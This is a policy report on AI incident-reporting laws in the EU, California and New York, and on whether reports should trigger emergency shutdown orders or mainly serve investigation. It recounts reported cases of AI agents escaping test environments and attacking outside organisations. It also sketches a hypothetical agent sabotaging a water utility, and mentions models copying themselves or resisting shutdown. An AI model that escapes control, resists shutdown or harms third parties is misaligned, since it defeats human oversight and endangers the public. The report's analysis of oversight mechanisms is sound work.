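# Incident reporting under EU, California and New York AI law as a trigger for government action

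## The reporting duties and what it means for a report to trigger action

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or slipped out of its developer's control. The European Union, California and New York legally require some AI companies to do this, and each has named an office to receive the reports. The office can then investigate the company, file the report with others and look for patterns over the years, or treat it as the first news of an emergency. In the last case, the report is an escalation trigger, which is a defined event or report that moves a government from routine handling of an incident to urgent action or a higher-level decision.

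### Who has to report, and to whom

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report any "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that leads to any of the harms the Act lists. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I), or because it has a sensitive use, such as critical infrastructure, hiring or policing (Annex III). The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that a provider is whoever develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name.

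The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened. *Article 73*, the European Commission's official copy of the provision with amendments up to July 2026, limits the duty for providers of medical devices and companies already subject to an equivalent EU reporting law. They need only report breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

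In July 2026 the EU changed who receives some reports about high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, directs these reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. They go there if the same corporate group built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then forwards the information to a national authority. The same-group rule does not cover critical infrastructure, so a report about an AI system that helps run a power grid would normally still go to a national regulator.

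Article 55 contains the Act's other reporting duty, which concerns models rather than uses. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission (2025) left Article 55 out of its draft guidance on Article 73.

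The practical detail for Article 55 is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission issued a matching form on 4 November 2025. The recitals of the Omnibus describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. A company that declines to sign must still report under Article 55.

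California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in *SB 53*, its analysis of the bill shortly before passage, that frontier developers of every size must report "critical safety incidents", the state-law counterpart of the EU's serious incidents. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), where members of the public can also file reports.

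New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), describes the final version as closer to California's law than the first. The two laws now have the same computing and revenue thresholds. Reports under the RAISE Act go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office).

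The two states' laws differ slightly in scope. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts universities doing academic research. California's SB 53 has no such exemption and is not expressly limited to companies based in California.

Illinois has its own frontier-AI measure, SB 315. A developer active there has to check its terms separately, because complying with California or New York law does not by itself establish compliance in Illinois.

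| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; for some systems, the AI Office | Disputed: 2 August 2026 on a literal reading, otherwise 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
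| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers of any revenue | Cal OES | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers of any revenue, for models with a link to New York | DFS office | From 1 January 2027 |

Formal enforcement of the general-purpose model rules, including Article 55, began only on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

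Article 73 covers systems on the EU market, while the California and New York laws apply to the company that trained the model. The state reporting forms include a question about whether the incident arose from the company's internal use. This difference matters a good deal for emergencies, because a model that does damage from inside the laboratory before it goes on sale is outside Article 73 but may well fall within the state laws.

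### Does Article 73 apply yet?

The Omnibus postponed the EU's high-risk rules, but apparently not the incident reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act. It delays three sections of Chapter III, the chapter containing the classification rules and providers' main obligations, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus doesn't change its wording or give it a new date, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply.

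Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reads the law this way, at least for most Annex I products, and describes the duty as "brought forward". The wording explains how a law about delay could have this effect. The original Act delayed the Annex I classification *and the corresponding obligations* until August 2027. The replacement clause delays only the three sections of Chapter III and no longer covers the corresponding obligations elsewhere in the Act.

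Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, written for the firms that Latvia's central bank supervises, instead gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting itself. The bank doesn't explain why, but Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, and it is hard to see how a company can be the provider of a high-risk system before that article applies.

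The other argument seems stronger because it rests on an express provision. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. (The ban on prohibited practices applies regardless of such changes, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Every system on sale today is on the market before December 2027. So even if Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, a company whose hiring software does harm next spring has a good case that it does not have to report it.

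Latvijas Banka is probably right about the practical result, then, and Digital Policy Alert is probably right about the start date as written. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding answer. Anyone planning an emergency response around Article 73 reports would be unwise to expect many before December 2027. Reports on machinery will take longer still, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and the Commission has to write equivalent reporting rules into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

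### What a trigger needs

Suppose a developer is using its own servers in California to test an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent finds a way onto the open internet, logs in to a water utility's control system and starts changing the chlorine dosing. The badly treated water will reach homes at about 8 a.m. This example shows what has to go right before a report can trigger a useful response.

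The law first needs to define a reportable event that someone can observe while there is still time to act. The engineer on night duty can recognise from the traffic logs at 2.20 that a model has entered an outside computer system without permission. If the law requires her to report only injuries, she has nothing to report until people have drunk the water and are in hospital.

Her message also has to arrive in time to prevent the harm. A reporting deadline limits only one part of the delay. Someone must detect the event, decide to report it, assess the report and act on it, all before the harm occurs. In the water case, these steps might take twenty minutes, two hours, one hour and half an hour. The total is three hours and fifty minutes, so the utility switches to manual control before six. If the company's lawyers need until Sunday to agree that the event is reportable, the company may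 still report well within its legal deadline, but too late to protect the people of the town.

For a report to trigger action, its recipient must have a duty to assess it. A web form that goes unread until Monday does not meet this requirement, and neither does an office that can choose whether to look at reports. The duty has to fall on a particular person who can tell a grave report from a trivial one at any hour and knows whom to call. Governments can and do respond to emergencies they learn about from the news or a worried executive's phone call, but a trigger makes it mandatory to look at the report.

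The recipient also needs the power to act, or a quick way to reach someone who does. In the example, that power could be used to order the developer to cut the agent off, or for something much milder, such as warning every water utility in the state to check its remote logins. In the first hours, warning third parties and getting the right officials into one call may do as much good as a shutdown order, and both are easier to justify when evidence is limited.

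A response needs all four parts to work. If each works nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four work together about two times in three (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). The parts also interact. A condition that an engineer can spot early will also catch many harmless events, so the recipient has more to sort through when speed matters most.

### What the four duties are for

As far as the legal texts and official accounts of their purpose show, lawmakers did not write any of the four duties as an emergency trigger, though some come closer than others.

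On paper, Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making a report trigger government action. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists quick action as an aim of the reporting duty, along with early detection of risks, accountability and public trust. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) identifies early warning for authorities as one of the purposes given in the draft guidance. Article 73 also requires the market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and national authorities to pass every serious incident on to the Commission immediately.

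Article 73 therefore has something in each of the four places. But it is modelled on product safety, where an authority deals with a dangerous product by having it withdrawn from sale. Even for incidents with the shortest reporting deadline, two days, the first measure could come nine days after the company learned of the problem without the company or the authority breaking the law. The authorities that receive the reports are also a weak point. The Omnibus cites member states' delay in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

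Article 55 is a supervisory tool. It requires providers to tell the AI Office about incidents and the measures they are taking, and companies can use the Commission's form to demonstrate compliance. A report may well lead the AI Office to ask questions or open a case, but neither the duty nor the form sets a deadline for the Office to respond.

The history of California's SB 53 suggests that its incident reports are meant more to provide transparency than to trigger emergency action, although they go to Cal OES, the state's emergency agency. The bill followed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch", with transparency as its means of securing safety. Legislators also narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to cases in which harm has occurred, which makes the definition firmer but means that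 reports come later. Cal OES must review developers' reports and send the legislature an anonymised summary every year.

SB 53 has one provision for emergencies. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The notice need not go to Cal OES. The committee's analysis says the reporting system should ensure that severe events are "addressed in a timely manner", but it mentions no duty for the agency that receives the notice to act on it.

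New York adopted the 24-hour notice and shortened the deadline for ordinary reports, but its reports go to an office within a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The office may share reports with other agencies at its discretion, and from 2028 it must publish anonymised findings each year. It can also issue rules requiring developers to provide more information after an incident, so the required content of reports could expand without a new statute.

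## The view that incident reports should set off government action

Some politicians and AI policy researchers want incident reports to trigger emergency government action, so that a report of a dangerous incident can quickly lead to an order that stops it.

Supporters of this view argue that when a model breaks out of a test environment, the evidence is in the developer's own logs, which the government cannot see. Unless the company reports the event, officials find out from the victims or the press, often after the damage is done. The company also has reasons to play the event down, because stopping the model would lose it revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, while much of the harm falls on strangers. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, said in a statement reproduced in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that AI companies "do not get to grade their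 own safety." Supporters conclude that someone who answers to the public should hear about the danger early and be able to overrule the company if it hesitates.

The most developed proposal for using incident reports to trigger government action is in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report by California's Government Operations Agency. The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, and Governor Newsom released the report on 18 November 2026.

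### The September executive order

Newsom commissioned the report through an executive order on 18 September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The recommendations were to cover outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and a "kill switch" for stopping a model in an emergency. Newsom also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California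 AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

Newsom had rejected a similar idea in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a large model. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, Newsom objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Supporters of the new proposals can fairly reply that the summer's incidents supplied some of the missing evidence. Those incidents show that agents can escape, but it is less clear whether a state order would have stopped them any sooner.

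### What California would change

The agency's first proposal is to widen the range of events that companies must report. SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting, as CalMatters notes, so a company may not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers but hurts nobody. Adding loss-of-control incidents would make the escape itself reportable, before anyone is injured. In the water utility example, the engineer could report the break-in as soon as she saw it.

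This is probably the most important change for anyone who wants reports to trigger government action, and also the hardest to draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the reporting proposals "very close to what I would've recommended" in a comment included in the Governor of California's collection, but added that a lot depends on the detail of the legal text. Cal OES will get more reports than it can handle if the law covers every occasion on which an agent opens a website it was told to avoid. But a law that covers only "serious" losses of control lets the company decide which incidents are serious, when it has the most reason to say that none are.

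The agency would also shorten the deadline. Under Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, a developer currently has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The proposal would reduce the deadline for most incidents to 48 hours. Companies would still have 24 hours to report "imminent catastrophic risks", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Legislators should be careful with that phrase, because SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the phrase replaced the current wording, the deadline for reporting an imminent danger to ten people could become longer than it is today, which the agency presumably doesn't intend.

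A 48-hour deadline would help most with incidents that unfold over days, such as an agent that keeps copying itself onto rented servers. Under the current rule, an official might first read about such an agent two weeks after the company found it. But neither a 48-hour nor a 24-hour deadline would help in the water utility case, where contaminated water reaches homes six hours after the agent gets out.

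Next, developers would have to prove that they can shut their models down. This is complicated because a company may be training a model in one data centre while thousands of customers run copies of it through cloud services. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news article on the report, states that a company's plan would have to include ways to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access, all coordinated with the cloud providers. Independent technical bodies would regularly test the plan and check, among other things, that a model cannot resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers.

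Parag Amin, a lawyer interviewed by Newsweek, compared this requirement to making businesses keep fire extinguishers. The comparison is a good one because a developer with a tested shutdown plan can contain an incident faster even if the state never issues an order. The requirement may be the most valuable part of the package.

Finally, the state would no longer depend on the companies alone for information. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continuously assess the large developers and give regulators their unredacted findings. An official who receives an alarming incident report could then compare it with what these organizations have already found about the model.

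It is unclear how independent these organisations would be. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. CalMatters reports that the agency wants the state to consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies choose their own. Bullock noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects the auditors and who pays them.

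### How a shutdown order would work

Under the proposal, as Al Bayan describes it, a developer must contain a fault as soon as it discovers one. The state steps in only if there is a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer fails or refuses to deal with it.

According to UA.News, an official would then need "compelling evidence" of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. That wording has passed through two news organisations, so it may differ from the agency's own, perhaps substantially. "Compelling evidence" would be a hard standard to meet overnight with only one company's preliminary report. A standard such as "credible reason to believe" would be much easier to meet but would lead to more mistaken orders.

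Even with enough evidence, the official could use only the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, with a full shutdown as the last resort. In the water case, the measure might be an order to cut the agent's internet connection. The company's other models, and other copies of the same model, could keep running.

The order would take effect immediately. A developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to comply unless a judge suspended the order. Officials would have to lift it once the imminent danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate what happened, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance.

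An incident report would be evidence for an official to weigh, perhaps alongside an auditor's findings or a call from a victim, and would not start this process automatically. The legislature would therefore also have to give someone the duty to assess reports at any hour.

### Where the legislation stands

As of 2 December 2026, the shutdown power and the 48-hour deadline were still recommendations. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office.

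That timetable already looks too optimistic. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he thought laws could pass in the next few months. Two state senators have made related proposals. Josh Becker has a bill on "pacing" AI development, and Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

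Newsom would prefer a special session, because laws passed in one could take effect immediately. But the new legislature takes office on 7 December, and Becerra is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call a session. Newsom plans a second executive order in the week of 7 December so that agencies can start administrative work before any bill passes. The order can prepare for the shutdown power, but the proposal still needs legislation.

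Xavier Becerra supports the main idea. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". He also said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", which leaves him room to change the details. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his campaign promised industry a say in the rules, though not control over them.

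### Objections to the shutdown power

Officials might stop a model that is not dangerous. Something like this may have happened in June 2026, when the White House used export controls to halt two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were still offline on the seventh day. The administration said it acted because it had learned from Amazon of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In *AI #173*, the commentator thezvi argues that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix faulty code, and that older models easily found the same weaknesses. His account is openly hostile to the decision, and the administration complained that Anthropic's chief executive had not taken the problem seriously enough. Even if the administration was right, the episode shows how hard it is to judge a technical warning quickly.

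California's proposal has several protections against such mistakes. Officials would need evidence of an imminent danger, would have to choose the mildest sufficient measure and would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. The mildest-measure rule may help less than it appears to, because in some cases no mild measure may be available. If thezvi is right, nobody could have removed the disputed ability from Fable without also taking away much of its ability to write code.

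The courts are the other protection, but under California's plan a judge hears the case only after the order has taken effect. Anthropic suggested a different sequence in a letter to Newsom, saying that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). A neutral decision-maker would then hear the state's case before any money is lost.

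A court could probably act fast enough for an incident that develops over several days, but is much less likely to when officials have three hours. One compromise would be an order that takes effect at once but lapses after a few days unless a judge confirms it. If the state was wrong, the company would lose at most a few days' business, and the state would have to defend its evidence even if the company did not sue.

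A governor could also misuse the power. The ability to switch off a company's main product is a potent threat even if unused, and California's governors have their own quarrels and ambitions. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and the state's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week the report came out. The evidence requirement and the right to go to court address this risk. The inquiry afterwards is a weaker safeguard, because Cal OES is part of the governor's office and its task would be to learn lessons rather than decide whether the order was justified. An inquiry by the state auditor or a legislative committee would be more convincing.

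Vague drafting would make both error and misuse more likely. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026), a blog post for companies' risk officers, warns that a law can authorise a shutdown in a sentence without settling what evidence is enough, who may act on it or whether anyone has tested the procedure. California's report addresses the testing, but the legislature still has to define terms like "imminent" and "serious risk" so that an official and a judge would apply them in the same way.

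It is also unclear whether one state should be able to interrupt a service that people use all over the world. An order against a company in San Francisco could cut off a hospital in Ohio or a bank in Germany, whose users have no vote in California. Companies might argue in court that California was regulating business beyond its borders. Andrew Freedman, who supports the report, expects "debates about the power of the states and the power of the federal government".

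Newsom replies that California is filling a gap left by Washington. Rubenstein (2026) goes further in *The Myth of Inevitability*, arguing that states may have a moral duty to protect people if Congress does not act. These are good reasons for a state to want the power, but they don't settle whether it may lawfully use that power on a service with users everywhere. The least-restrictive rule helps more, at least in some cases. For example, an order to stop one experiment on a company's own servers in California would barely affect anyone in Ohio.

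A federal law would avoid much of this problem. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the new Congress might support kill switches and mandatory incident reporting to Congress (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). He is cautious because President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. A report to Congress would also be a poor emergency trigger, because a legislature cannot order anything at short notice.

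California's reach also has a technical limit. According to Al Bayan, the agency acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Once a model has copied itself to a computer abroad or been stolen, the developer may be unable to obey an order to stop it. Supporters of the proposal can cite this as a reason for faster reporting, since an order is most useful while the developer still controls every copy.

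### What has to be true for the view to work

The case for using incident reports as a trigger depends on several factual claims:

- Developers notice dangerous incidents early. A deadline that runs from discovery does not help if the company discovers the incident a month late, or hears about it from the victim.
- Enough time remains between the report and the harm for someone to act. This is plausible for an attack that lasts a week and much less so for one that is over in an afternoon.
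- Officials can tell a grave report from a minor or mistaken one while the evidence is still incomplete.
- The government can add something to what the developer is already doing. If companies have usually contained an incident by the time they report it, a shutdown order will rarely matter, and the main benefit of a fast report will be the chance to warn other possible victims. The order matters when a company refuses to act, or when it needs help from a cloud provider that won't cooperate without one.
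- The model is still somewhere that an order can reach.

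## The view that incident reports should mainly serve investigation and learning

An incident report that comes too late for a shutdown order to matter can still help prevent the next incident if someone works out what went wrong and tells other developers. On the second view of incident reporting, reports are most useful for this purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes reporting systems in other fields similarly, as a way to gather information to warn users, inform later regulation and develop best practices.

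### What GovAI proposes

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes a detailed case for investigation. It argues that current laws don't reliably ensure that dangerous incidents are reported and independently investigated, or that they are used to make the industry safer.

The brief's main example is the breach of Hugging Face in July by agents that OpenAI was testing. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU law does not require an outside investigation, and developers don't routinely have to share what they learn. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

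GovAI also points out that the public heard about this year's incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. This is much weaker evidence of a gap in the law than the California officials' statement. Authorities keep most incident reports confidential, so the public wouldn't have heard about the incidents through those reports anyway.

The brief recommends that companies also report "near misses" (events that could have caused harm but did not) and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. To give them evidence, the law would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. The Hugging Face case shows why tracing matters. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that five days passed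 between Hugging Face's announcement that an AI agent had attacked it and OpenAI's disclosure that its own models were responsible.

Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures and face follow-up checks that they had done so. Other companies would also learn from the failures. GovAI also wants governments to try out "safe harbours", legal promises that a company that reports early and candidly will avoid some of the usual consequences.

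These arguments are compatible with emergency triggers. GovAI asks for timely and reliable information, and mandatory reports of near misses and internal incidents would also give officials earlier warning of an emergency.

### Why near misses matter

Harm is rare compared with the failures that could have led to it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and a separate estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

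A rule that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99% of that hospital's reports. The ratio for AI agents may be very different, but the same could happen with AI. Suppose agents at three companies escape onto the internet forty times through the same badly configured software. Each company sees about a dozen harmless escapes and patches its own system. An office that received all forty reports could warn every other user of the software before another agent escaped the same way and reached a water utility.

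The US federal government has begun to collect such reports, though reporting is voluntary. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance in October that defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent seriously overstepping its operator's controls. Developers can report these events to the three agencies. The guidance also asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

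People disagree about whether near-miss reports should be compulsory. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because broad mandatory rules would make serious reports harder to spot and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum has an obvious interest in this position, since its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to file the reports. But the concern about volume is fair, and Wei and Heim share it.

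A compromise would be to require companies to report a short list of near misses, such as any unauthorised entry into an outside computer system, and to punish them for hiding a near miss but not for the near miss itself. Wei and Heim find general agreement in the safety literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

### How consequences discourage reports

Suppose a week's shutdown would cost a developer $100 million, and its lawyers estimate a 2% chance that reporting an ambiguous incident will lead to one. Reporting then has an expected cost of $2 million. If the fine for hiding the incident is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, hiding it has an expected cost of only $200,000. The company can avoid a clear report without lying, by taking another week to decide whether the event meets the legal definition or by describing a break-in as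 "unexpected network activity".

Companies fear legal action and added scrutiny as well as shutdown. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and when the engineers knew would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Arnold and Llerena add that under a largely voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

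Other industries have used both delay and narrow wording. Wei and Heim report that when American car-safety rules were vague about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same faults the regulator had identified. Fear of litigation can also lead firms to keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

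But reporting can also be cheaper than silence. If the fine were $10 million and the chance of detection one in two, the expected cost of silence would be $5 million, more than the cost of reporting. Under California's proposal, a company that contained the incident itself would not face a shutdown order, so it would have less to fear from reporting than the first calculation suggests. The learning view's objection is strongest against a system where the report itself, rather than the failure to contain the danger, triggers the order.

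### The evidence from aviation and elsewhere

The best-known example of reporting without punishment is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines. NASA removes the pilot's identity before sharing the report, and the FAA generally cannot use it for enforcement. According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, the FAA waives the fine for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but accidents, crimes and deliberate violations get no protection.

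A pilot writing in CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?* says he reported his own error because the system offered "a credible place to tell the truth". According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since it began in the mid-1970s, some with safety information that was not available anywhere else.

This is good evidence that a protected system can attract many useful reports, but weaker evidence that protection was the cause, because there was no comparable group of pilots reporting without it. The American railways offer a partial comparison. Their regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, so protection was clearly not enough to persuade the rest.

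The other numbers in Wei and Heim are also mixed. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though the survey did not measure whether they actually reported more. By contrast, the review describes a study by Kesari (2023) of laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, who can take them to court. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

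Fear of consequences probably suppresses voluntary reports, especially from individuals. The evidence that it suppresses mandatory reports from large companies is much weaker, and none of this research tests what happens when a report might shut down a company's main product.

The analogy with aviation is also weaker because anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. A report without a name is hard to trace to one pilot among so many, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped would probably let rivals guess whose it was. A confidential channel for individual engineers might be closer to the aviation model, although an employer could often work out which engineer had written the report.

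An industry proposal may soon provide better evidence. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a draft scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. The draft cites ASRS as a model. But Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but joining is easier than submitting reports that could embarrass them. If members submit such reports without legal protection, the argument that consequences deter reporting will look weaker.

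### Learning without the power to act

Aviation also provides the most serious evidence against relying on learning alone. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) reports that a very similar near miss had happened in 2013, and that in 2023 the FAA turned down a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport. The FAA moved to separate helicopters from planes only after the crash.

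The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, is the usual model for an independent AI investigator. Its independence helps it get cooperation, but it cannot order changes. In FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, says that recommendations from similar collisions going back decades had been "rejected, sidelined or just plain ignored". She said many people were afraid to talk to her investigators, even in an industry famous for confidential reporting. She also complained that the FAA still lacked a simple definition of a close call.

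For AI, this makes GovAI's follow-up checks at least as important as the investigations. Speed also matters, because the board took about a year to finish its work on the Washington collision, and a developer may replace its leading model several times in a year. Lessons about monitoring and test environments would probably last longer than lessons about one model's behaviour, but only if investigators published interim findings.

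### Can one report serve both purposes?

Wei and Heim found that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the two aims often call for opposite designs. But emergency action is easier to combine with learning than punishment is. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane proposed a British system that would quickly coordinate the response to a major incident and then investigate its causes.

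The simplest way to combine them is a short alert followed by a full account. In the water utility case, the engineer first needs to report only which agent got out, what it reached, whether it is still connected and whom to call. She could send that in five minutes, while finding the cause might take weeks. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for severe AI incidents, and Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice when a longer report would interfere with containing the problem. Sending a short alert first also addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that reports are unreliable when deadlines assume the analysis is finished.

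Two-stage reporting solves the timing problem but still leaves companies with a reason to withhold information, because even a five-line alert could lead to an order. Separate reporting channels are meant to reduce that incentive. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, along with an independent investigation agency. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one supporter of a federal database suggests mandatory reports for events such as deaths and infrastructure disruption, and voluntary reports for near misses.

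That would put the dividing line in the wrong place for emergencies. At 2.20 a.m. the break-in at the water utility has not hurt anyone, so it could go into the slow, voluntary channel when a fast response would help most. It would be better to divide reports by whether the danger is continuing. If the agent is still running or its copies are unaccounted for, the company should have to alert someone who can act. If the company has contained the incident and no one else is exposed, a confidential report to investigators is enough.

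The law could also let officials use the alert to stop a danger or warn possible victims, but not as evidence for a fine. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests liability protection for companies that take part in reporting, with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Protection from all lawsuits could leave victims to pay for the damage, so it would be fairer to keep the report itself out of court while letting victims prove their case from other evidence.

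### What the view depends on

The first assumption is that serious AI incidents resemble earlier, smaller ones. If the first catastrophic failure is of a new kind, even a thorough archive of near misses will contain nothing like it, and the government will need emergency powers however much it has learned from past reports. This year, AI systems at more than one company escaped from test environments, which suggests that at least some failures repeat.

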